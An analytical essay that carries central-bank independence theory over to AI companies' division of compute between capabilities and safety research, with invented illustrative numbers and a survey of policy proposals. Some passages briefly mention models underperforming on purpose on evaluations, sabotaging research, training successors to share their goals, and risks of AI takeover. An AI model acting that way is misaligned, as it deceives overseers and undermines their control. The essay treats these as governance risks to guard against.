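Output lost in recessions is a more direct measure of the cost. The United States lost output worth about 1.8% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation in the early 1980s. Germany lost about 3.6%. This was puzzling because the Bundesbank had the better reputation, and a trusted bank should be able to lower inflation with less lost output. Across Debelle and Fischer's wider sample, countries with more independent central banks also lost more output in recessions. Debelle and Fischer suspect that the Bundesbank had credibility in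 the bond market but not in the labour market, so that independent banks "have to prove their toughness repeatedly, by being tough".

In the same paper's data, however, countries with steadier inflation also tended to have steadier growth, the opposite of the trade-off in Rogoff's model, although the relationship depends heavily on Greece. Debelle and Fischer think countries with independent banks probably have better central bank staff and more disciplined governments, which inflict fewer shocks on their own economies. In a published comment, the economist Robert Hall compared tough central bankers to tough judges, who may convict the innocent, and said the answer seems to depend on whether one looks at the variability of growth or the depth of recessions.

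Debelle and Fischer propose accountability as the remedy for excessive toughness, because they think a central bank that doesn't answer to elected officials is very likely to become too conservative. The Federal Reserve had to explain itself to Congress, while the Bundesbank was not accountable to the German legislature. Debelle and Fischer wanted each bank to become a little more like the other.

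### What political pressure does to prices

Laws change rarely, but politicians can pressure a central bank at any time. Carola Binder collected reports of such pressure on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards, using country briefings sold by business intelligence firms. *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (Halac and Yared, 2020) summarises her finding that about 10% of central banks face pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher, more persistent inflation. Her data can't fully establish whether the pressure or the inflation came first. Politicians complain most about interest rates when rates are high, and rates are often high because inflation is high.

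*Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2024) tries to isolate the effect of pressure on one central bank. Thomas Drechsel used archives to assemble a record of personal contacts between US presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Contact alone doesn't show pressure, since a president may have good reason to call the chair during a banking crisis. Drechsel therefore relied on the period before the 1972 election, when historians know that Richard Nixon repeatedly pushed the chair, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy. He used that episode to identify which movements in the contact data reflect pressure, then traced what happened to the economy afterwards.

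He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, eventually raises the US price level by roughly 7 to 8%, with no clear gain in output. Expected inflation rises more than it does after an ordinary interest rate cut, so this looks a lot like the outcome Barro and Gordon predicted. The exact size should be treated with some caution because the method relies on a single episode, and in 1971 Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed wage and price controls.

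### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has seven governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms, and the law allows the president to remove one only "for cause". President Donald Trump had been calling for lower interest rates when, in August 2025, he announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). He alleged that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime. No earlier president had tried to remove a governor in the bank's 113 years (Rugaber, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026).

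Cook sued, and two lower courts left her in office. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court also left her in office, by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the reasoning. A governor is entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and Cook had received neither. Courts may review the president's reasons and may keep a governor in office during the review. The majority set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, but declined to define "cause" fully. It left open whether Trump could remove Cook on these facts.

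The same day, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Court decided that presidents can dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The majority exempted the Federal Reserve because of its historical link to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept at some distance from politicians. The Fed is the only exception so far, and a new agency would struggle to claim a similar history. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

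Meanwhile, Trump had appointed Kevin Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell as chair. On September 16, 2026, a few months after Warsh took over, the rate-setting committee voted unanimously to raise interest rates. It was the first increase in more than three years, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026), and it came as war with Iran made inflation harder to control. Trump called the board "hostile" but defended Warsh (Carter, *Trump rips 'hostile' Fed board after interest rate hike but defends Warsh*, 2026).

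The president wanted lower interest rates and chose the chair, but the central bank still raised rates. That is encouraging for delegation, though it is a single decision, made when inflation was plainly a problem. The new chair also had an unusually strong reason to look tough, because people doubted the chair's independence.

Trump then tried again to remove Cook. The court had said in a footnote to its June ruling that nothing prevented him from doing so if he followed the proper procedure. On October 9 he set up a three-person "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations, made up of his chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two other administration officials. In November Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The White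 House has said it may hold the hearing without her. The hearing is set for December 14, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026). As of early December 2026, Cook still has her seat and her vote.

### What has protected central banks

Long, overlapping terms slow down a government that wants to take over a central bank. The Federal Reserve's board has seven seats with 14-year terms, and one term expires every two years, so a president fills two seats on schedule in a four-year term. A president who captured the whole board would control seven of the twelve votes on interest rates, while the heads of regional reserve banks would hold the other five. Debelle and Fischer found no separate link between appointment rules and inflation, but they compared countries whose leaders rarely tried to fire central bankers. These rules matter most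 when a leader does try, and they then depend on a court to enforce them.

A central bank's independence also depends on money. The Federal Reserve funds itself from the interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress can't cut its funding through the annual budget. Central banks also need protection from having to pay the government's bills. In Debelle and Fischer's model, if the central bank dislikes inflation more than the finance ministry does, society is worse off when the ministry can set a deficit in advance and leave the bank to cover it by printing money.

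A published target lets outsiders see when the bank has given in to political pressure. After the September rate rise, Warsh referred to the committee's "2% goal", which anybody can compare with the official price figures. Halac and Yared model how such a limit can survive without outside enforcement. In their model, political pressure varies over time and only the central bank knows how strong it is. The best self-sustaining arrangement is a cap on inflation. People expect low inflation as long as the bank stays under the cap. If it breaks the cap, expectations jump and the country goes through a spell of high inflation before the cap returns. A strict cap can be worth having even if extreme pressure would break it, as long as such pressure is rare.

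In this model the public's reaction restrains the bank, and something similar happens in real economies. Shoppers notice prices every week, unions ask for higher pay at the next wage round, and bond investors can push up the government's borrowing costs within hours. Voters dislike inflation too, and if Posen is right, so do banks with influence over legislators. A government that attacks its central bank therefore risks a backlash fairly soon.

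## From interest rates to compute: where the model fits and where it fails

Rogoff's model carries over to an AI company if a shortfall in safety research takes the place of inflation. A conscientious company dislikes the shortfall, much as a government dislikes inflation, but the shortfall also gives the company something it wants. The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured how large safety's share of compute needs to be, so the algebra can only show which assumptions matter.

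### The model with compute in it

Let s be the safety share the company chooses and s̄ the share that the danger calls for. The shortfall is z = s̄ − s. Let x be the company's lead over its rivals, in the same percentage points. Staff, regulators and rivals expect a shortfall of zᵉ, and the company gets ahead only by exceeding it:

x = z − zᵉ + η

The shock η averages zero. It might be a rival's breakthrough (negative) or the company's own (positive). The company's loss is

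½[(x − k)² + z²]

where k is the lead it would like to have. This is the monetary model with λ and b set to 1, except that the loss now belongs to the company and not to society.

Suppose s̄ is 40%, k is 20 points and a typical shock is also 20 points. At crunch time the company keeps moving compute out of safety until moving one more point is no longer worth it, which happens when z = k − x. Outsiders are right on average, so the lead averages zero. The shortfall averages 20 points, which means the company does, on average, half the safety research it should.

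| Who decides | Average safety share | Share after bad news (η = −20) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, at the time | 20% | 10% | 500 |
| An agent with δ ≈ 2.2 | 34% | 29% | 347 |
| A fixed rule of 40% | 40% | 40% | 400 |
| An authority told to aim at 60% | 40% | 30% | 300 |
| An authority that wants no lead, told to aim at 40% | 40% | 30% | 300 |

The fourth row applies Svensson's lower inflation target in reverse, setting the target above the intended result. The authority wants a lead as much as the company does, so it falls 20 points short of its 60% target and ends up at 40%. It would miss on average every year, and outsiders would have to understand that this was intended.

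In the last row, k is zero, so the authority has no wish to be ahead. It still responds to shocks because it minds falling behind. This may be the most practical design, because it is easier to check whether people own shares in a company than how much they care about safety. The two designs don't work together, though, because an authority that wants no lead will deliver 60% if it is told to aim at 60%.

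### Does a lead come only from surprise?

Only surprise inflation raises output, so the compute version needs a reason why a company gains no lead by falling short of its promise when everyone expected it to. One reason is that a company nobody trusted would lose the recruits and the lenient treatment from lawmakers that its promise had won. Another is that rivals who might have slowed down because of the promise would have hurried instead.

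But chips are not much like wage contracts, because a cluster that moves from safety to capabilities trains a stronger model whether or not anyone expected the move. If expectations don't affect the lead at all, then the lead is x = z + η. The company balances the lead against the shortfall and picks an average shortfall of 10 points, which means a safety share of 30%. It would pick the same share a year in advance, because outsiders' beliefs don't affect the calculation.

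There is no time inconsistency here. Allocating 40% was never the company's best plan, so a promise to do it would be insincere from the start. The 10-point shortfall harms others, as pollution does, and most of the people who bear the risk have no say in the decision.

A company in this position gains nothing by appointing one of Rogoff's agents. With δ at 2.2, the share would rise to about 35%, but the company's own loss, leaving out shocks, would rise from 100 to 128. The company would appoint such an agent only if its owners were unusually public-spirited or the law required it.

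The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that outsiders' expectations cancel half of the gain, so that x = z − ½zᵉ + η. At crunch time the company settles on a share of about 27%, but in advance it would choose to bind itself to 32%. About 5 of the 13 missing points therefore come from time inconsistency, and the company would welcome help with those. It intended the other 8 from the start, so an authority it designed purely for its own benefit would stop at 32%.

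### Three reasons for breaking the same promise

Preferences can also change between the promise and crunch time. The founders may leave, or the company may go public, and the new leaders may want a lead more than their predecessors did. In the version of the model where compute gives a lead regardless of expectations, founders who don't want a lead would sincerely promise 40%. Successors who want a 20-point lead would choose 30%, and those who want a 40-point lead would choose 20%.

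Delegation can help when new managers have different preferences from the founders, since it lets the founders bind their successors. But it is harder to justify than in the case of time inconsistency, where the company itself wants the restraint when asked beforehand. Here the old management wants it and the new management doesn't, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count. The new managers may even have a good reason to reject it, such as evidence that the danger is smaller than the founders thought.

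All three causes look the same from outside, because in each case the company promised one share of compute and delivered a smaller one. The best clue to the cause is probably which limits the company will accept. A company worried about its own time inconsistency should welcome limits on itself alone, provided they come early enough. One worried about rivals will refuse to be bound alone but will support a rule that binds everyone. A company whose preferences have changed will resist both.

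Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change. The company now wants legislation that would bind every frontier developer.

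That pattern fits competition best, but it isn't conclusive, because supporting a law that may never pass commits a company to little. Anthropic had also already gained some benefits from looking careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A promise that attracts staff in 2023 and becomes a burden in 2026 looks at least partly like time inconsistency.

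### The careful company and its rivals

The obvious objection to a safety-minded authority inside one company is that the company will lose to rivals without one. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing.

Adding a second company makes the problem clearer. Suppose each company's lead is its own shortfall minus its rival's, and there are no shocks. If the rival gives safety 40% of its compute, the best reply is 30%. The best reply to 30% is 25%, and to 25% it is 22.5%. Both companies end up at 20%, where neither has a lead and each has a loss of 400. A law holding both at 40% would cut each company's loss to 200.

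Now suppose that one of them appoints an agent with δ at 2.2. The rival may ease off too, since it has less reason to fear falling behind. The shares then settle at about 32% and 26%, and the appointing company's loss falls to 370. But if the rival ignores the appointment and stays at 20%, the appointing company's loss rises to 512. The argument therefore depends on whether restraint by one company leads to restraint by others.

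Amodei's "race to the top" is a bet that competitors will copy a company's good safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one. This is some evidence for the bet, but copying a policy document is much easier than giving up chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low.

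Some promises in Anthropic's current policy depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development until it can contain catastrophic risk or loses its lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will match them or delay. It makes no firm promise for the case that makes crunch time dangerous, in which a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too.

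There has been one small test of this objection. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional people from building models to safety and security. Its shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors evidently don't always punish caution. But the delay was short, and rumours that weekend of a large Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption could explain some of the rise.

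In the same announcement, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. That is roughly a fifth of the wait he proposed for all companies, which is about what one would expect from a company held back by competition.

Even a national law would not bind foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A rule for all American companies could therefore slow them down for up to about a year before China caught up. Racing is also less useful if China can steal the results. An authority inside one company could use only that company's lead over its nearest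 competitor, which is probably much shorter.

### What central banks have that a compute authority would lack

Central banks have an agreed measure of success, the inflation target. *Inflation Forecast Targeting* (Svensson, 1996) explains that it is hard to judge a bank by this target because interest rates take a year and a half to two years to affect inflation, and other things affect it in the meantime. Svensson proposes judging the bank by its published forecast of inflation two years ahead.

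The safety share resembles the interest rate, which is a tool rather than a measure of results, and AI safety has no equivalent of the price index. An auditor can count the chips used for safety research without learning how much they improved safety, and the company can relabel capabilities work as safety work. The authority could publish forecasts of risk, as Svensson's central bank publishes forecasts of inflation. But a central bank can compare its forecasts with new price figures every month, while a forecast that catastrophe is unlikely may look right for years even if it was reckless.

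Anthropic's experience shows how hard the measurement is. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice between April and July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

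Monetary policy decisions are also made repeatedly. A central bank that makes a mistake this quarter can correct some of it in the next, and the public gradually learns how the bank behaves. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, adds that where reputation matters, it may help to choose an unusually patient central banker, perhaps by offering a long term of office. Patience is less useful if the important decisions all come within a year or two, because there is no later period in which to benefit from a good reputation.

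Repetition also explains why a central bank can do good even if the government could eventually abolish it. Surprise inflation raises output only temporarily, so Rogoff thinks short-term protection may be enough, provided that revoking the bank's powers takes time. A lead in AI may not fade in the same way. If the gains compound, a few months of diverted compute could matter for years, so the protection would have to last for all of crunch time.

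The speed of AI progress makes these problems worse. In one of its worked examples, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI takes a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at almost everything. An interest rate change takes about that long to affect inflation. An authority whose results were judged on a central bank's timetable would first be judged as that period ended. It would have to make decisions within weeks, using information that comes mostly from the company it is supposed to restrain.

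Finally, the loss formula doesn't account for mistakes that can't be undone. It treats ten points too little safety as being as bad as ten points too much, and it lets good years make up for bad ones. Neither assumption is reasonable if one error could be fatal. The AI Futures Project concludes that checks after the fact are no use against this kind of risk, so an assessor has to look ahead. An authority would then restrain a company based on forecasts that nobody can yet prove.

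### Who should be allowed to decide

Even if the authority worked, it might be wrong to give a few unelected people this much power. In his 2018 book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposed seven tests that a task should pass before a legislature hands it to an agency insulated from everyday politics. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. The table applies the tests to the safety share, with rough verdicts in the last column.

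| Tucker's test | Interest rates | The safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Yes, as an inflation rate | Only loosely |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major cost | Yes | The cost is major, but people disagree about how much risk to accept |
| Commitment is a real problem | Yes | For part of the shortfall |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly | Unproven, and much of the expertise is inside the companies |
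| The agency makes no big choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly | Doubtful |
| Legislators can oversee the agency | Yes | Perhaps, with access to company data |
| Public esteem can hold officials to the goal | Yes | Probably |

Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that expertise alone doesn't justify independence, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to elected politicians. The best reason for independence is a need for credible commitment. In the mixed example above, time inconsistency accounts for only 5 of the company's 13 missing points, and ordinary regulation could in principle deal with the rest. But governments may have a commitment problem of their own, since a president who favours strict limits today could be tempted to waive them when another country gets close. That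 would be a reason to insulate the regulator as well.

The fifth test is the hardest to pass. Moving a large amount of compute could decide which company leads the industry, and possibly which country does. It could also move a lot of money, since Axios puts the AI-linked share of the stock market at roughly 40%. Tucker would leave choices of this size to elected politicians. They could set the goal and a permitted range for the safety share, and the authority could choose the share within that range, much as New Zealand's government set an inflation path and left the interest rate to the central bank.

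Central banks' efforts to prevent financial crises may be a better comparison than their setting of interest rates, because crisis prevention looks much more like AI safety. Money and Banking points out that American law sets the Federal Reserve no numerical target for financial stability, that much of the relevant information is confidential to individual banks, and that the tools are still developing. It still finds the commitment argument for independence compelling in this area. So failing to fully meet Tucker's tests needn't rule out delegation.

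The same article describes a less encouraging case, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress gave the bureau a single director and a budget that Congress doesn't control each year, but the two parties never agreed on what the bureau was for. After the 2016 election, the president's budget director took over as acting head, and policy changed sharply. If a narrow majority created an AI authority, its policy could also change sharply after an election.

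Tucker wrote his tests for public bodies. A company can delegate its own decisions without asking voters, so a private authority needs less democratic permission. The authority still affects people outside the company who had no part in choosing it, and they have a fair claim to know what it decides and why.

Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, ask which tasks suit unelected officials. They assume that politicians want enough votes to win the next election, while top officials want to look competent to their peers and future employers. Officials therefore do better where ability varies a lot and matters more than effort, because they have more to gain from showing their ability. They also do better where promises are hard to keep, or where small groups with a great deal at stake might capture a politician. All of these conditions describe decisions about AI compute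 fairly well.

Two of the paper's other conditions favour giving a task to politicians. The first is that the public may change its mind about what it wants, since politicians have to follow the voters while an official follows the mission written at the start. Views on AI could change quickly after an accident or a medical breakthrough. Alesina and Tabellini suggest letting politicians revise the official's mission from time to time, as the British government does with the Bank of England's inflation target. The second condition is that somebody has to compensate the losers, which an authority that controls only compute can't do.

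Their model has two more warnings for anyone designing a compute authority. In one version, officials put all their effort into the task that their mission names and none into the other. An authority judged on the safety share would protect the share and might ignore whether the research was any good. The model also measures how noise weakens an official's incentive to work. The incentive is proportional to

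σ²(ability) / [σ²(ability) + σ²(luck)]

If luck explains as much of the variation in results as ability does, the incentive is half what it would be with perfect measurement. If luck explains nine times as much, it is a tenth. A year without a catastrophe reveals very little about the people in charge of preventing one, so professional pride may not keep them diligent. (Noise weakens politicians' incentives too, so this isn't an argument for putting politicians in charge.)

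A body without control can still be useful. Alesina and Tabellini describe watchdogs that tell voters what a politician is doing, which makes short-sighted policy less rewarding at the next election. A similar watchdog could publish the share of research compute each company devotes to safety. That would make companies' promises easier to check and raise far fewer worries about legitimacy than giving the body control. It would work only if staff, customers or lawmakers reacted before crunch time was over.

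The paper also predicts that politicians will keep the tasks that bring in money and favours and delegate the ones likely to end in blame. If executives behave similarly, a company will readily let an independent body review its safety reports but will keep control over how its chips are divided.

### When the authority is too zealous

Rogoff's 1986 paper gives the example of a country that suddenly needs money for a war. A central bank that cared only about inflation might do great damage by refusing to allow any extra money. The same problem arises in the compute model. If a typical shock is 40 points instead of 20, an authority that insists on 40% whatever happens does worse than the company deciding for itself.

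Large shocks are easy to imagine in AI. A careless rival might be weeks away from a dangerous system, or criminals might have got hold of a powerful model. The best response might be to build stronger defensive AI as fast as possible. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. An authority that kept to its usual division of research compute during such an emergency could make everyone less safe.

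The authority could also do harm in quiet times. People would blame it for a disaster, but few would notice a medical treatment that arrived two years late because the compute had gone to safety research, so it would be inclined to ask for too much safety compute. Some of the extra compute might be wasted if there weren't enough good ideas for safety experiments. The authority would also lack an equivalent of the inflation figures that a central bank can use to see when it has been overcautious.

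Supporters of a strict authority can reply that too much caution wastes money and time, but too little could lead to an irreversible catastrophe. This seems right for the industry as a whole, but the argument is weaker for a single company, because losing the lead to a careless rival might also be irreversible. Anthropic makes this point when it warns that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. Its warning could be true even though it is convenient for any company that would rather not slow down. A very strict authority is therefore easier to defend when it covers every company than when it covers one.

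An authority over a single company probably needs some way to relax its requirements in an emergency, and the company will be tempted to call ordinary problems emergencies. Rogoff saw the same danger in vague exceptions to a monetary rule. Tucker would have the law state in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers in a disaster, and he would allow its independence to be suspended only by a formal measure that the legislature and the public can see.

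## Outside bodies that could set the safety share

No outside body yet decides how an AI company divides its compute, but several groups have worked out how one could. The body would need to know how much compute the company has and what the company does with it. Someone would have to decide which work counts as safety research. The body would also need either a rule for changing the safety share as the danger grows, or discretion to change it.

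### Counting and sorting the work

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives auditors two jobs. They have to confirm that the compute they can see is used as the company says. They also have to make sure there is no compute they can't see, because a company could follow the rules in its audited data centres and break them elsewhere.

The second job matters even for rules that don't mention compute. If a law barred a company from using its newest model for research, inspectors would have to check that no hidden cluster was running the model, and that no customer was doing research with the public version and passing the results back to the company.

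*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how the accounts might work. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took. It converts hours on different kinds of chip into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company then publishes the totals, and an independent auditor checks them.

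Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. Most hard cases therefore count as capabilities work, which leaves the company less room to relabel such work as safety. The rule also penalises some good research, such as a safety team's work on making models follow instructions better, which would count against the company's capabilities allowance.

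### The August 2026 proposal

The AI Futures Project published its first detailed plan about a week after the employees' letter. Under its main proposal, each leading company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The project's forecasters are confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. If the danger were already close, they would begin with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

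The 70% keeps revenue coming in, but it also creates a loophole, because a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and then buy the data back. To close it, the company would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on its customers' data. Auditors with roughly the access of a trusted employee would check that it complied.

Safety research that gets a quarter of all compute gets a much larger share of research compute. If 25% of all compute goes to safety research and 5% to capabilities research, safety has 25 of every 30 research chips, or 83%. The table compares this with Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company. For that company, safety research means any research that doesn't improve capabilities. Compute that sits idle or runs filters against misuse is left out.

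| Case | Outside customers | Capabilities research | Safety research | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Dean's example, before any limit | 19% | 64% | 4% | 6% |
| Larsen and Dean's example, after a limit | 51% | 19% | 11% | 37% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 70% | 5% | 25% | 83% |

Larsen and Dean's plan, published on the AI Futures Project's blog in November, would cap capabilities research at about 15% of compute and set no minimum for safety. In their example, capabilities research loses 45 percentage points of compute, of which 32 go to serving customers and only 7 to safety research. But a cap does weaken the temptation to give safety too little compute, because once a company has reached its limit on capabilities research, giving another chip to safety reduces its revenue somewhat but not its lead.

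They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, the burst of very fast progress they expect once AI improves itself. They don't think a year is likely to be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

Under the August plan, the government would measure how capable the leading models are, perhaps with an index that combines many tests, and change the minimum percentages if progress was still too fast. Some of the tests would be private so that companies couldn't prepare for them. A company might also train its models to do badly on purpose. The forecasters think auditors could catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks to see what it can really do, or by having AIs read the company's research records.

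An index of how fast AI is improving gives the authority a measure more like an inflation figure than the safety share is. The government would set a target speed for capabilities and adjust the shares to reach it, much as a central bank adjusts interest rates. But the index doesn't measure whether the safety research is working.

### Publication in place of judgment

Because the forecasters doubt that a regulator could separate safety research from capabilities research, the August plan has auditors check whether the work done on the safety compute is public. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would fund all of that work and then have to give the results to its competitors, so it would do better to put the same effort into its small private allowance.

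By default, the company would publish the results and code from every job run on the safety compute. It could withhold some code with prior approval, such as code that revealed how its models are built. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure any advance in capabilities became public.

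Requiring a company to publish more of its experiments gives it less reason to cheat, but the company may then keep its best models and methods out of them. The safety work could then be less relevant, studying systems that differ from the ones that matter.

The forecasters don't know where the right balance lies, so they would start with a floor of around 5%, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities. The auditors could adjust the publication rules until the floor produced useful safety research without much capabilities progress, and the government could then raise the floor towards 25%. The forecasters want companies to try a floor of 5 to 20% now, partly to work out these details before crunch time.

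Publication removes a reason to cheat but doesn't give companies a reason to do good research. A company could meet its floor by having agents run thousands of pointless experiments, which is easy when agents are so cheap, though outsiders could at least see that the experiments were pointless. As an alternative, the forecasters suggest keeping the research private and having auditors judge whether it is really about safety, which is the judgment that publication was meant to avoid. The auditors would also estimate how much the company's own models would gain from the research, and the government would adjust the floor accordingly.

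### Buying time at the wrong moment

A fixed share slows research by a similar proportion throughout, so it adds the most time to whichever stage would have taken longest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI would need 12 months to get from automating coding to matching the best human researchers, and another 3 months to far surpass them. If the fixed share makes research take three times as long, the stages take 36 months and 9 months. That adds 30 months, 24 of them in the first stage.

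The forecasters would rather have most of the extra time in the second stage, and they have two other proposals that might do this better.

One option is a lag, under which companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies would lose little when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as the newest one. The rule would have its largest effect when progress is fast and the old model is far behind, which is also when it is most needed. People who doubt that progress will ever be that fast can accept the rule and expect to give up little. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

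A lag doesn't set a safety share, though, so the company could still use every research chip for capabilities work, with help from older models. The forecasters therefore suggest that the government could add a safety floor. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the LessWrong users elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

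The other proposal is to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would combine their estimates. The forecasters give the example of a limit of about 1% a month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would reach about 40% in 17 months. The forecasters admit this is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which assessors put the risk of a takeover at 75% at full speed, and expect the limit to reduce it to around 40% while America stays ahead of China. The forecasters are highly uncertain about the real numbers.

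A risk limit lets the company find the cheapest way to be safe. It might move compute to safety research, use a slower design that is easier to understand, or withdraw a model that misbehaves. Only the first of these would count toward a compute floor. But a monthly limit may do little for safety research that takes years to produce results, and companies would try hard to persuade the assessors that their models were safe.

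In August the AI Futures Project said a risk limit was its best guess at the ideal system, if governments could run it well. By November its blog had published Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which argues against relying on one for now. Westover argues that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe, so assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under strong pressure to let companies continue. He thinks companies would probably carry on with dangerous work, now with official approval.

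Westover also objects that, because of the time inconsistency problem, people have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous. A company is more convincing if it gives something up now. As a stopgap, he would accept a six-month lag, or a limit on capabilities research at 10% of the compute companies have at the end of 2026. That limit would become a smaller share of companies' compute as they bought more chips.

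### If-then reallocation

IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies moving any compute yet. It wants the government and the companies to agree in advance on the level of danger that would trigger its proposed shift of compute and researchers into safety work, defences for society or useful products.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would write the guidelines after consulting companies and outside experts. The guidelines would cover how to divide resources between capabilities research and the work of monitoring, controlling and aligning AI, and how to make the shift without bankrupting any company. IFP separately suggests that CAISI could sign contracts with companies and subsidise compute for their safety teams. Unlike any of the limits, a subsidy would make it cheaper for a company to keep a promise.

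As IFP argues, people can probably agree on an if-then rule more easily than on an immediate limit, since those who doubt the danger expect never to reach the threshold. But IFP's guidelines would be voluntary, and it says companies needn't follow them to the letter. A company that accepted them in 2026 would face the usual temptation to abandon them later. It could also dispute whether it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic's repeated revisions of its own threshold for automated research suggest that this would be easy. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one.

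### Amodei's plan

Amodei's November plan for legislation would give a government agency a lot of power over AI companies, but very little over how they divide their compute. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices. The government could block a model's training, internal use or public release.

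The waiting period of 60 to 90 days comes closest to controlling allocation. It would bar a much stronger new model only from capabilities research, so the company could use it for safety work straight away. Safety teams wouldn't have to compete with capabilities teams for use of the new model during that period, but they would still have to compete for chips, because capabilities teams could keep using older models for their research.

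The agency could lengthen the wait substantially. This would give it something like a central bank's instrument independence, since the law would set the aim and the agency would choose how long companies have to wait.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if it stayed in place throughout, would delay these milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but he thinks even the 14-day wait is worth having as practice.

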